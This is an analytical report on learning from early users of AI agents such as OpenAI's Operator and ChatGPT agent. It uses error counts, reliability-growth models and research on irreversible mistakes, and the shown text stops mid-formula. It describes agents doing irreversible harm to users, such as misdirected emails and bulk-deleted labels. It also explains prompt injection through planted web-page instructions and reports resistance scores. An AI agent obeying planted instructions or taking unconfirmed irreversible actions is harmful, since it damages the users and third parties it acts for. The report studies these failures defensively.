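# Learning from early users when AI agents' failures cause real harm

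## What companies mean by learning from early users

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps and using what happens at each step to improve it before the next. Software firms have worked this way for decades. AI companies now apply the method to agents, systems that take actions such as buying, deleting or sending, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presents the method as a way to make its products better and safer, since real use turns up failures that testing misses. It is harder to show that the method makes a product safer than that it makes it better, especially when the product is an agent.

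A chatbot's user can usually keep a wrong answer from causing harm by ignoring it, checking it or asking again. An agent's user often learns of a mistake only after the agent has cancelled a flight or deleted a database. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can act in a web browser and in a terminal with limited network access, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. OpenAI's newer personal agent, "dots", schedules meetings, makes travel arrangements and debugs computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The people who try such products first still supply the company with information, but some of them are now harmed by the mistakes it learns from.

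### The vocabulary of early release

Early users are people who use a product during a beta, a research preview, an invitation-only period or its first release. A beta is a version that its maker considers usable but unfinished. "Research preview" means much the same, but also signals that the company wants to study how people use the product. Neither label determines how many people get access or what would make the company withdraw the product.

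A staged rollout is stricter. The company opens the product to a small group and moves on to larger groups only if the product meets set conditions. Engineers use an automated version called a canary release, in which they send a change to a small share of traffic and compare its error rate with the old version's. The software automatically restores the old version if the new one produces more errors. This works very well when the problem is a slow web page, but less well for an agent, because restoring the old code doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

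An agent's reliability is how consistently it does what someone asked without harmful side effects. This is different from its capability, which is whether it can do the task at all. An agent that can book flights but books the wrong one every twentieth time is capable but unreliable.

An AI agent's failures can cause financial or relational harm. Financial harm is loss of money, or of data or service that costs money to restore. Relational harm is damage to a person's ties with others or to their emotional wellbeing, through what an AI sends in their name or how it talks to them. Either can result from an irreversible action, one that nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. Ordering the wrong shoes from a shop with free returns is easy to reverse, but a private message sent to the wrong colleague can't be taken back, even if it costs no money.

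### OpenAI's argument

The idea of learning from early users is older than AI agents. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman recommended giving the technology "early and frequent contact with reality" to catch prediction errors, in a passage that Willison, a programmer and blogger, quoted in April 2023. Brockman also suggested releasing many slightly better models instead of occasional large upgrades.

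*How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles OpenAI published in early March 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument for learning from early users. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive as a sudden jump. If that were right, developers could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one, and it would make sense to practise extreme caution in advance. The company now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It therefore argues that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI adds that releasing in steps gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

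The argument therefore depends on each system resembling its predecessor closely enough for lessons to carry over. In an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI concedes part of this in its statement, which describes insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones and allows that the company may someday restrict a risky model to trusted users or constrained environments. The resemblance between chatbots and agents seems to be among the weakest, since a company that has spent years watching people read answers has learned little about what happens when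 software takes actions itself.

OpenAI took that step with a limited group in January 2025, when it released Operator, which controlled a web browser by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, explains why the group was limited. Before release, OpenAI had hired outside "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Because Operator could act on the live internet, OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that might do real harm, and some built mock websites and mailboxes to work in. Their findings therefore might not capture the worst that could happen. OpenAI concluded that it should open Operator to a small set of users and monitor them closely before a broader release. This meant that the first users could encounter harms the testers had been unable to test for safely.

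OpenAI did have a rough idea of how much could go wrong. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
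- two cases of email labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

Five failures in a hundred tasks is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 11 per cent. Still, the result measures failures against the number of tasks and separates errors by how hard they are to undo.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have, and the company estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. Operator also refused some tasks, including banking transactions, and on sensitive sites a feature called watch mode paused it when the user looked away. OpenAI promised to use feedback to improve "safety and reliability" and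 to widen access slowly as it learned. It did not tie this promise to an error rate, so Operator was a limited preview rather than a staged rollout in the strict sense.

Six months later, OpenAI released Operator's successor much more widely. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced access for Pro, Plus and Team subscribers within days, and for business and education customers in the following weeks. The agent kept Operator's confirmations, refusals and watch mode, but OpenAI acknowledged that having more tools and more users still made its "overall risk profile" higher than Operator's. Only slideshow creation was labeled "beta".

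OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter than the launch post. He wrote that "in the spirit of iterative deployment", OpenAI would "warn users heavily and give users freedom to take actions carefully", as reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025). He advised against high-stakes uses until the company had had a chance to study and improve the agent "in the wild". In January, OpenAI had kept the group of Operator users small so that it could watch, whereas much of the protection with ChatGPT agent depended on users having read the warning.

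OpenAI's position has since become more cautious, at least for its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). In its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a model goes through contained research and then internal deployment before anyone outside gets it, so learning from use continues but starts with employees.

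### The quarrel over GPT-2

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI also said that the old belief in a sudden jump had led it to treat GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, with caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, had been closely involved in that release and disputed this account. As Nolan reported, Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution had rested on expecting a jump. He was worried about the burden of proof. If caution in 2019 now counts as a mistake, he argued, a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back, and otherwise it will "just keep shipping".

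OpenAI's own documents from the time mostly support Brundage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Along the way it learned things relevant to the next release. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Automatic detectors of machine-written text reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent. The company also said in advance that a worrying finding from a research partner or malicious use of the August model might stop the final release. Larger language models had appeared elsewhere by the time of that release, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-2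 1.5B release*, the company kept to its stages to give others a test case of the whole process. In a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) still called GPT-2 a "staged release" and wrote that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model.

MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that OpenAI had at first decided not to release the model and "revised its stance" in May, so the staged release may look more planned in retrospect than it was in February. That doesn't make the 2025 account accurate, because whatever the company first intended, it released the model in steps and learned something at each one.

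OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but the wording of the statement did change. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier version that described a caution "disproportionate" to the systems' power and a model that OpenAI "didn't release". The current version says "outsized" and "initially didn't release". Adding "initially" brings the sentence slightly closer to Brundage's version, though what prompted the change is unclear.

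For agents, the useful part of this dispute concerns when to stop. GPT-2's staged release mattered because nobody can recall a model once its files are public, so each stage had to justify the next. thezvi supports iterative deployment for now, but only if a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". The same essay calls OpenAI's practice primarily a business case that happens, for now, to agree with the safety case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher and told Nolan that the approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI can answer that it controls a hosted product and can restrict access at any time, which it could not do with published model files, but restricting access to an agent prevents only future actions and does not undo past ones.

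### Finding failures and fixing them

Most defences of early release fail to separate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that release reveals failures that tests miss. The second is that what a company learns from those failures makes the product more reliable.

There is little reason to doubt the claim about discovery, because users do things that the designers of a test suite didn't think of. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, written after about two years of offering its models to outside developers, reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. In July 2026, after a trial inside the company, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concluded of pre-release tests that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss".

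A company may discover a failure and not know how to fix it, or fix it in one setting while it persists in another. It may also learn something real that has nothing to do with reliability. One lesson OpenAI reported from Operator was that many user requests were better suited to its research tool, so it merged the two products. That was a good product decision, but it is not evidence that the next agent will send fewer emails to the wrong person.

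OpenAI has published some figures that cover the move from preview to wider release. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and one on the more capable o3. Three of the tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions on a web page, hoping the agent will obey them.

| How often the agent... | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
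|---|---|---|---|
| asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| ignored irrelevant planted instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| resisted attacks that made it go and fetch data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five measures, but the results are less bad than they look. OpenAI noted that the confirmation figure understates the true rate, and the agent always asked before completing financial transactions, where a missed confirmation would do the most harm. The injection tests also covered the model alone, without the monitors and filters around it. But this before-and-after comparison is between different models with different tools and has no control group, so it cannot isolate what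 six months of user feedback contributed. Every score might have been lower without that feedback. The figures do show that a release is not always more reliable than the previous one simply because people used the previous one.

### The learning loop

Early use makes an agent more reliable only if someone notices a failure, the company learns of it, works out the cause, changes something, and checks that the change keeps working. These steps make up what this report will call the learning loop. If any step is missed, the company has incidents but no improvement. The five serious errors from Operator's trial illustrate where the loop can break.

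Users can easily tell when a dinner order is wrong. They may not notice that a medication reminder was set for the wrong date until someone misses a dose, and perhaps not even then. When an email goes to the wrong person, the first to know may be a stranger who doesn't know an agent wrote it.

Then the failure has to reach people who can act on it, through a complaint or the company's own monitoring. Users may not complain, because they blame themselves or simply fix the damage and move on. Monitoring also has gaps, some deliberate. When a user of ChatGPT agent takes over the browser to type a password, OpenAI does not collect what they type. This protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves that part of the session out of the record if something goes wrong later.

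Diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure, and the same symptom can have several causes. OpenAI sorted Operator's dangers by whether the user, the model or the website was at fault, and a payment to the wrong account could come from any of the three. The company diagnosed some failures before launch by inspecting failed tests. It found that Operator kept reading long strings of characters off the screen by sight, which led to errors that copying and pasting would have avoided. A complaint that "it entered the wrong number" would not have revealed this cause.

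A company can fix a failure by changing the model or by changing what surrounds it, such as by asking users to confirm actions. Confirmations reduce harm by having the user catch the mistake, but the model's error rate may stay the same. They help only as long as people read what they are confirming. They also complicate any later claim about reliability, because OpenAI has said that it will keep adjusting how much oversight it asks of users in order to make the agent more useful. After a few months with few incidents, a company may conclude that it can remove a safeguard.

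Checking whether a fix worked is the step that companies can most easily skip or do badly. After one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of prompt injections that Operator's monitor caught from 79 to 99 per cent in a single day. The repair was impressively quick, but the test set consisted of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, so the result shows that the monitor recognised attacks of a kind the company had already seen. A convincing check would use new cases and measure failures as a share of tasks attempted, because complaints can also fall when people stop using the product or stop reporting problems.

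Learning from early users exposes people to harm that they may not have agreed to risk. Altman defended the launch of ChatGPT agent by arguing that it was important to "begin learning from contact with reality". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* replied that responsibility for any loss fell on the user, and that a product with hundreds of millions of users would almost certainly produce victims. In October 2026 Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. He excluded "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. A deleted photo archive or a ruined friendship is far from catastrophic in that sense, so it is presumably among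 the harms he thinks the world should accept. An early user who has read the warnings has arguably accepted those harms, but a person who receives a misdirected email has not, because the warnings are shown only to the user.

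## How many failures it takes to learn, and what they cost

Each failure that a company learns from harms someone, so it matters how many failures the company needs. We can roughly estimate the number with probability theory. Suppose an agent books flights and, on average, buys a ticket for the wrong date once in every 1,000 bookings. Suppose also that the company hears about every wrong ticket and that bookings don't affect one another. Both assumptions make the company's job look easier than it is.

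### Finding a fault and checking the repair

If an agent fails with probability p on each task, it completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the booking agent, p is 0.001, and this chance reaches 95 per cent after about 3,000 bookings. The company should expect three wrong tickets in that many bookings, or one if it stops the trial at the first failure.

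A company can use the same formula to interpret a trial with no failures. Since (1 − p)ⁿ drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tasks is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. By this rule, 3,000 clean bookings make a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but the rate could still easily be 1 in 2,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm.

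Now suppose that engineers change the agent and believe they have halved the failure rate, to 1 in 2,000. To show this, the company can run the old and new versions side by side. A conventional test allows a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about this many tasks:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

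The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For the booking agent, the formula gives about 47,000 bookings on each version. The old version would fail about 47 times and the new one about 24 times, for a total of 71 failures. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the failure rates, confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of bookings and therefore more failures.

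A wrong ticket might cost $200 if the airline charges a fee to change it, or $50,000 if the traveller misses a contract signing.

| What the company wants to know | Bookings | Expected failures | Loss at $200 each | Loss at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fault exist? | 3,000 | 3 | $600 | $150,000 |
| Did the repair remove it completely? | 16,000 | 8 | $1,600 | $400,000 |
| Did the repair halve the failure rate? | 94,000 | 71 | $14,200 | $3.55 million |
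| Did the repair cut the rate by a tenth? | 3 million | 2,800 | $560,000 | $140 million |

Confirming that the repair halved the failure rate does about 24 times as much harm as finding the fault. At $200 a failure, a company could refund everyone. Few companies would knowingly let customers lose $3.55 million to confirm a partial repair. Checking a complete repair does much less harm, because a new version with no failures soon differs clearly from the old one. Measuring even one rate precisely takes a lot of data. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that an observer needs about 30,000 cases to put a 95 per cent upper limit of 1.1 per cent on a true rate of 1 per cent.

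The side-by-side test also raises an ethical problem, because about 47 of the 71 failures happen to people whom the company has left on a version it believes to be faulty. If the failures are serious, the company will probably move everyone to the new version at once and compare the results with its old records. This spares those users, but a change of season or customers could distort the before-and-after comparison.

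A bigger company gets its answer sooner, but with just as many failures. If its agent makes a million bookings a day, it collects the 94,000 it needs in a little over two hours, and 71 of them still go wrong.

Under-reporting increases the number of failures it takes to learn. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* advises drug-safety analysts to repeat their calculations with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to 10, to allow for unreported cases. The same factor may not hold for agents, but if the company heard about only one wrong ticket in ten, it would need about 30,000 bookings and 30 failures to be 95 per cent sure of learning that the fault existed. Confirming that a repair had halved the failure rate would take about 700 failures.

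### Why reliability grows slowly

The booking agent so far has a single fault, whereas real software has many. Engineers have studied how products with many faults improve since at least 1964, when Duane noticed a pattern in tests of aircraft accessories. As the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of US defence testing, explains, such a programme runs a system until it fails, looks for the cause, changes the design and tests again. Duane plotted total failures against total testing time on logarithmic scales and found that the points fell roughly on a straight line. This means that failures accumulate as a power of time:

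M(T) = aTᵇ

Here M(T) is the expected number of failures up to time T, and engineers estimate a and b from the data. The failure rate at time T is abTᵇ⁻¹, which falls as testing continues if b is less than 1. Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model in 1974, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity popularised it, so engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model.

The "growth slope", 1 − b, determines how quickly the failure rate falls. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives typical industrial slopes of 0.3 to 0.6. With a slope of 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much total use and twice as many total failures. If the booking agent has failed 20 times in its first 10,000 bookings and improves at this slope, its current failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 bookings. It will reach 1 in 2,000 after a total of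 40,000 bookings and 40 failures, and 1 in 10,000 after a million bookings and 200 failures. At $50,000 each, those 200 failures cost $10 million. With a slope of 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as much total use and five times as many total failures.

It is also hard to tell where a product is on the curve. In NIST's worked example, a system failed ten times in a 1,500-hour test, including three times in the first 43 hours. Under the model, the average time between failures had reached an estimated 310 hours by the end of the test, but the 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

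The National Research Council panel accepted these models for planning tests and, if their assumptions were checked, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that the models fail beyond the very near future. So a company whose agent has improved for three months shouldn't use that trend to predict its reliability at the end of the year.

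Improvement slows because some faults cause failures often and others hardly ever do, and the frequent ones turn up first. Each later repair takes longer to reach and lowers the failure rate by less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this with test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total running time rose almost twelvefold.

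The best-known evidence on rare faults comes from Ed Adams's study of failures in IBM software, published in 1984. Adams found that only about 2 per cent of faults caused most of the failures, according to Hatton's *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (2001). Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in some 5,000 years of running. Jones's *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) points out that most collections of software faults don't record how much the software was used, but IBM had these figures because it charged customers by machine usage.

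Adams's results offer some support for early release, up to a point. If a few faults cause most of the trouble, a small group of users will soon run into them, and repairing them will help a lot. After that, learning from failures brings slower improvement. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running will probably never be seen on one machine, but it will appear about 200 times a year across a million machines running continuously. There is also no reason to expect rare faults to be milder than common ones.

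Suppose the booking agent's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from 1,000 separate faults, each of which produces one wrong ticket per million bookings. Even if engineers repair every fault perfectly the first time it appears, they need 500 failures, spread over roughly 690,000 bookings, to halve the rate. At $50,000 each, those failures cost $25 million, not including the cost of checking the repairs. If a single fault caused all the failures, the engineers might need only one failure to remove it.

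Adams's study, as cited by Hatton, found that one correction in seven was itself faulty. Hatton also describes spending three months, on and off, with a colleague tracing one wrong result to a single line in a program of more than 70,000 lines. Hatton explains that a fault becomes harder to identify the more things change between when it takes effect and when somebody notices. An agent that misreads a date on Monday and misses a payment on Friday may have taken hundreds of other steps in between.

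Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because the next repair is as likely to introduce a fault as to remove one. They note that most reliability growth models assume perfect repairs or average out the effects of bad ones. This omission is serious for an agent with access to somebody's money, because a bad repair can make the agent worse by any amount.

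### What a clean record is worth

A recent record without failures is limited evidence that a company's agent will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence it should give an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 3,000 bookings without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also go without one is 50%. Littlewood and Strigini were considering aircraft equipment, which had to fail less than once in a billion hours. An observer with no other information would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Similar arithmetic makes it hard to prove a driverless car safe by counting miles.

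An engineer who knows how a system works may reasonably trust it more than the test results alone would justify. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but show that the engineer's conclusion then depends almost entirely on that prior belief. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million, an engineer must have more or less believed it before the test.

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. They objected to readers who had drawn fixed numerical limits from their original paper, since what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computers had also made very long simulated tests practical, but a long simulation doesn't show whether the simulator is realistic or whether the program that marks the results is right. A developer could run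 the booking agent through a million purchases on a mock airline site without spending anyone's money, and still learn little about how it handles a real site that changes its layout overnight.

The 1993 paper's treatment of a developer's track record may be its most relevant part for AI companies. If a method of building systems has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases in a row, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. This calculation assumes that every release has the same chance of success, which is optimistic when each model can do more than the last.

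### Mistakes that nobody can undo

So far this section has assumed that each failure has a price, which a company could in principle pay and carry on learning. Researchers who study the mathematics of trial-and-error learning have usually made the same assumption. They measure a learner by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of a good reference strategy. The usual guarantee is that average regret per task shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million tasks and 10,000 in its first hundred million meets this standard, because its average has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The total number of mistakes still rises, which is acceptable only if later successes can make up for earlier mistakes.

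*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learning when some mistakes are irreparable. It uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle's crash, so the term covers many of the irreversible actions an agent might take against a single user. In the paper's model, the learner's score is the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe on each task. If the booking agent bought a wrong ticket once in 1,000 bookings and each error were irreparable, its chance of getting through 3,000 bookings without a catastrophe would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A trial long enough to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault would therefore have the same chance of causing a catastrophe.

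A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result here. Earlier research avoided the problem by assuming that every error was recoverable, by telling the learner what was safe, or by letting it ask for help. Some guarantees in the first group measured only how well the learner did from its current position, so a learner already stuck in Hell counted as a success. A company does something similar when it reports an excellent failure rate for this month and leaves out the users who lost their data last month.

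Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the learner a mentor, who can show it what to do in the current situation before it acts. They first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of tasks becomes almost certain to cause catastrophe as the number of tasks grows, even though the mentor could certainly have avoided it.

The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner has to guess in any section it hasn't asked about. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the learner asks for advice 1,000 times in a million tasks, and each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner then has to guess in at least nine tenths of the tasks, and about half of those guesses are wrong, so its chance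 of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem is positive but needs stronger assumptions. The mentor's behaviour has to come from a known family of strategies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Advice must also carry over, so that what was safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weighted list of candidate strategies. It queries the mentor occasionally at random to update the weights, and also whenever a situation is too far from those it has already queried. As the number of tasks grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of tasks that require a query go to zero.

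They may go to zero very slowly. If k numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions in T tasks grows roughly as T to the power (4k + 1)/(4k + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in the first million tasks when k is 1, and about 720,000 when k is 10. A real learner might ask fewer. Still, flight bookings vary in more than ten ways, so the theorem gives a company little reason to expect its agent to manage without supervision soon.

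An agent can avoid catastrophe by refusing every task, so the 2025 paper also covers how well the agent performs. In it, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with a mentor can come close to the mentor's overall performance while asking for help less and less often, even when its actions permanently change what it can do later and nobody resets it. Useful learning is therefore possible in principle even when mistakes are irreversible.

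In both papers, however, the learner gets its lessons from advice given before it acts. In the 2024 model, it never observes how risky its own choices were. This differs from releasing an agent, letting it fail and studying the complaints. The confirmations in OpenAI's Operator are closer to the mentor's advice, because a user can stop a bad purchase before it goes through. But a user who clicks "yes" without reading is a poor mentor, and one who doesn't know which of two files is the backup can't help even after reading carefully. The guarantees in the 2024 paper only compare the learner with its mentor, who may be far from perfect. For high-stakes uses, the paper therefore recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that if none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

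### Different users and new models

All these calculations apply only to the tasks the agent received. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test and repair a system in the cold, then test it in the heat. It may fail more often in the heat, even though it now has fewer faults.

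Early users of an agent are likely to be more technical than later ones and more willing to watch what it does. Suppose the booking agent goes wrong in one of every 20 bookings with wheelchair assistance. If early users request assistance in 1 booking in 1,000, the fault appears once in 20,000 bookings, and a preview of 3,000 bookings has only a 14 per cent chance of revealing it. If later customers request assistance in 1 booking in 50, the same agent fails this way once in 1,000 bookings, which is 20 times as often.

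Some evidence suggests that ordinary software behaves this way. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of conditions that turned faults into failures changed. In October 2026 the blog Shape of Code described tests of AI-written programs in which changing the distribution of inputs affected the results much more than changing the random seed. Neither study looked at agents, where the difference between early and later users could be larger or smaller. A company can reduce the problem by inviting people who resemble its future customers and by counting failures separately for the groups it worries about. It then needs enough bookings in each group, since 3,000 bookings may include only three with wheelchair assistance.

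After developers replace the model, evidence about the old version still has some value, but nobody knows how much. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing as little as possible between versions, and point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. The National Research Council also warns that adding functions may make a system less reliable, if the new parts introduce more failures than the repairs removed.

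The test may also take too long. A preview with 1,000 users who each make five bookings a week would take almost 19 weeks to collect the 94,000 bookings needed to confirm that the failure rate has halved. If the company replaces the underlying model every three months, it will replace each model before the test of that model is finished.

### Learning at a lower price

A defender of early release can accept this arithmetic and still argue that small stages limit the total loss. Suppose the agent has completed n tasks without a failure, and the company makes the next stage n tasks long. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next stage should produce at most about three failures on average. For the booking agent, the expected loss would be up to $600 or $150,000, depending on how much a wrong ticket costs. The company can calculate this beforehand and decide who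 will pay.

This is a good argument for starting small, though it has two weaknesses. The estimate assumes that failures happen independently, but a bad update could affect every user on the same night. Small stages also tend to miss rare faults. A preview of 3,000 bookings has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 bookings, so the company will probably discover it after the agent has reached many more people.

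A company can learn about severe failures from near-misses, without waiting for the failures themselves. If the booking agent still picks the wrong date once in 1,000 bookings, but users catch 19 out of 20 of these mistakes on the confirmation screen, the company can count every wrong date, including those caught before purchase. It still needs to see 71 wrong dates to confirm that a repair halved the rate, but only three or four of them lead to a wrong purchase. At $50,000 per wrong purchase, the expected loss falls from $3.55 million to about $180,000.

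It is unclear how often severe agent failures come with low-harm warnings of this kind. Eight of the 13 errors in OpenAI's trial of Operator were easy to reverse, so mild mistakes occur alongside serious ones, but that doesn't show they share a cause. Plaut and colleagues mention only in a footnote that a learner may sometimes detect "close calls". To learn from near-misses, the company must also record them itself, without waiting for complaints.

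Engineers can verify some repairs without counting failures. If an agent makes wrong purchases, the company can remove its access to payment cards. Engineers can then check before release, without risking anyone's money, that the payment system rejects every request from the agent. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend that dangerous machinery have its safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts that engineers can analyse separately from the rest. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

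However, the check has to cover the real system, not just the description of it that a proof covers. An agent that has lost access to the card might still email a hotel and ask it to charge the card on file. Telling the model not to spend money doesn't count as removing the permission, because the model may not follow the instruction. An agent that cannot pay also cannot finish a booking, so the company can make this kind of repair only where users are willing to do that part themselves.

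## Experiments in training models on user behaviour

The calculations so far have assumed that engineers find and repair each fault, but AI companies can also train a model without diagnosing its faults. They record what users do with the model's output, then train the next version to produce more of what users kept, rated highly or came back for. Researchers can test this directly by comparing a model trained on user behaviour with one that wasn't. In most trials, this training increased the model's reward, but whether users were better off depended on what the reward measured.

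### Learning from plans that worked

The cleanest of these experiments, *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), involved no users. It imitated what happens when people publish a chatbot's good answers online and a company later trains on those web pages. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid. A program checked every plan, and the researchers trained the model further only on the correct ones, including those from earlier generations. If they had several solutions to a puzzle, they kept the shortest. They then gave the new model the same puzzles, and continued for five generations.

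By the fifth generation, the model solved 196 per cent more block puzzles, 401 per cent more rover puzzles and 196 per cent more Sokoban puzzles than at the start. The original model's block solutions mostly stopped at 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's ran to 35, so the model had learned more than how to format its answers. When the researchers trained it only on plans that had been checked as correct, the average number of solved block puzzles rose from 52 to 154. When they trained it on right and wrong plans alike, the average reached only 79, despite 11 times as many training examples.

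These percentages make the model sound better than it was, since it solved only 154 of 1,000 puzzles and failed on about 85 per cent. The fifth generation's training data contained 356 correct block plans, one per puzzle, yet the model solved fewer than half that many puzzles, so it failed on many whose solutions it had just trained on. Corrêa and colleagues also tested each generation on the puzzles it had practised on, because they wanted to know whether a model could build on its own successes. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle new puzzles.

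### The hidden reward

Nobody in this experiment wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour in reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues prove that the process was reinforcement learning anyway. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives plan y for puzzle x, and let R be 1 for a correct plan and 0 for a wrong one. A standard algorithm called REINFORCE changes the model's parameters in this direction:

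∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

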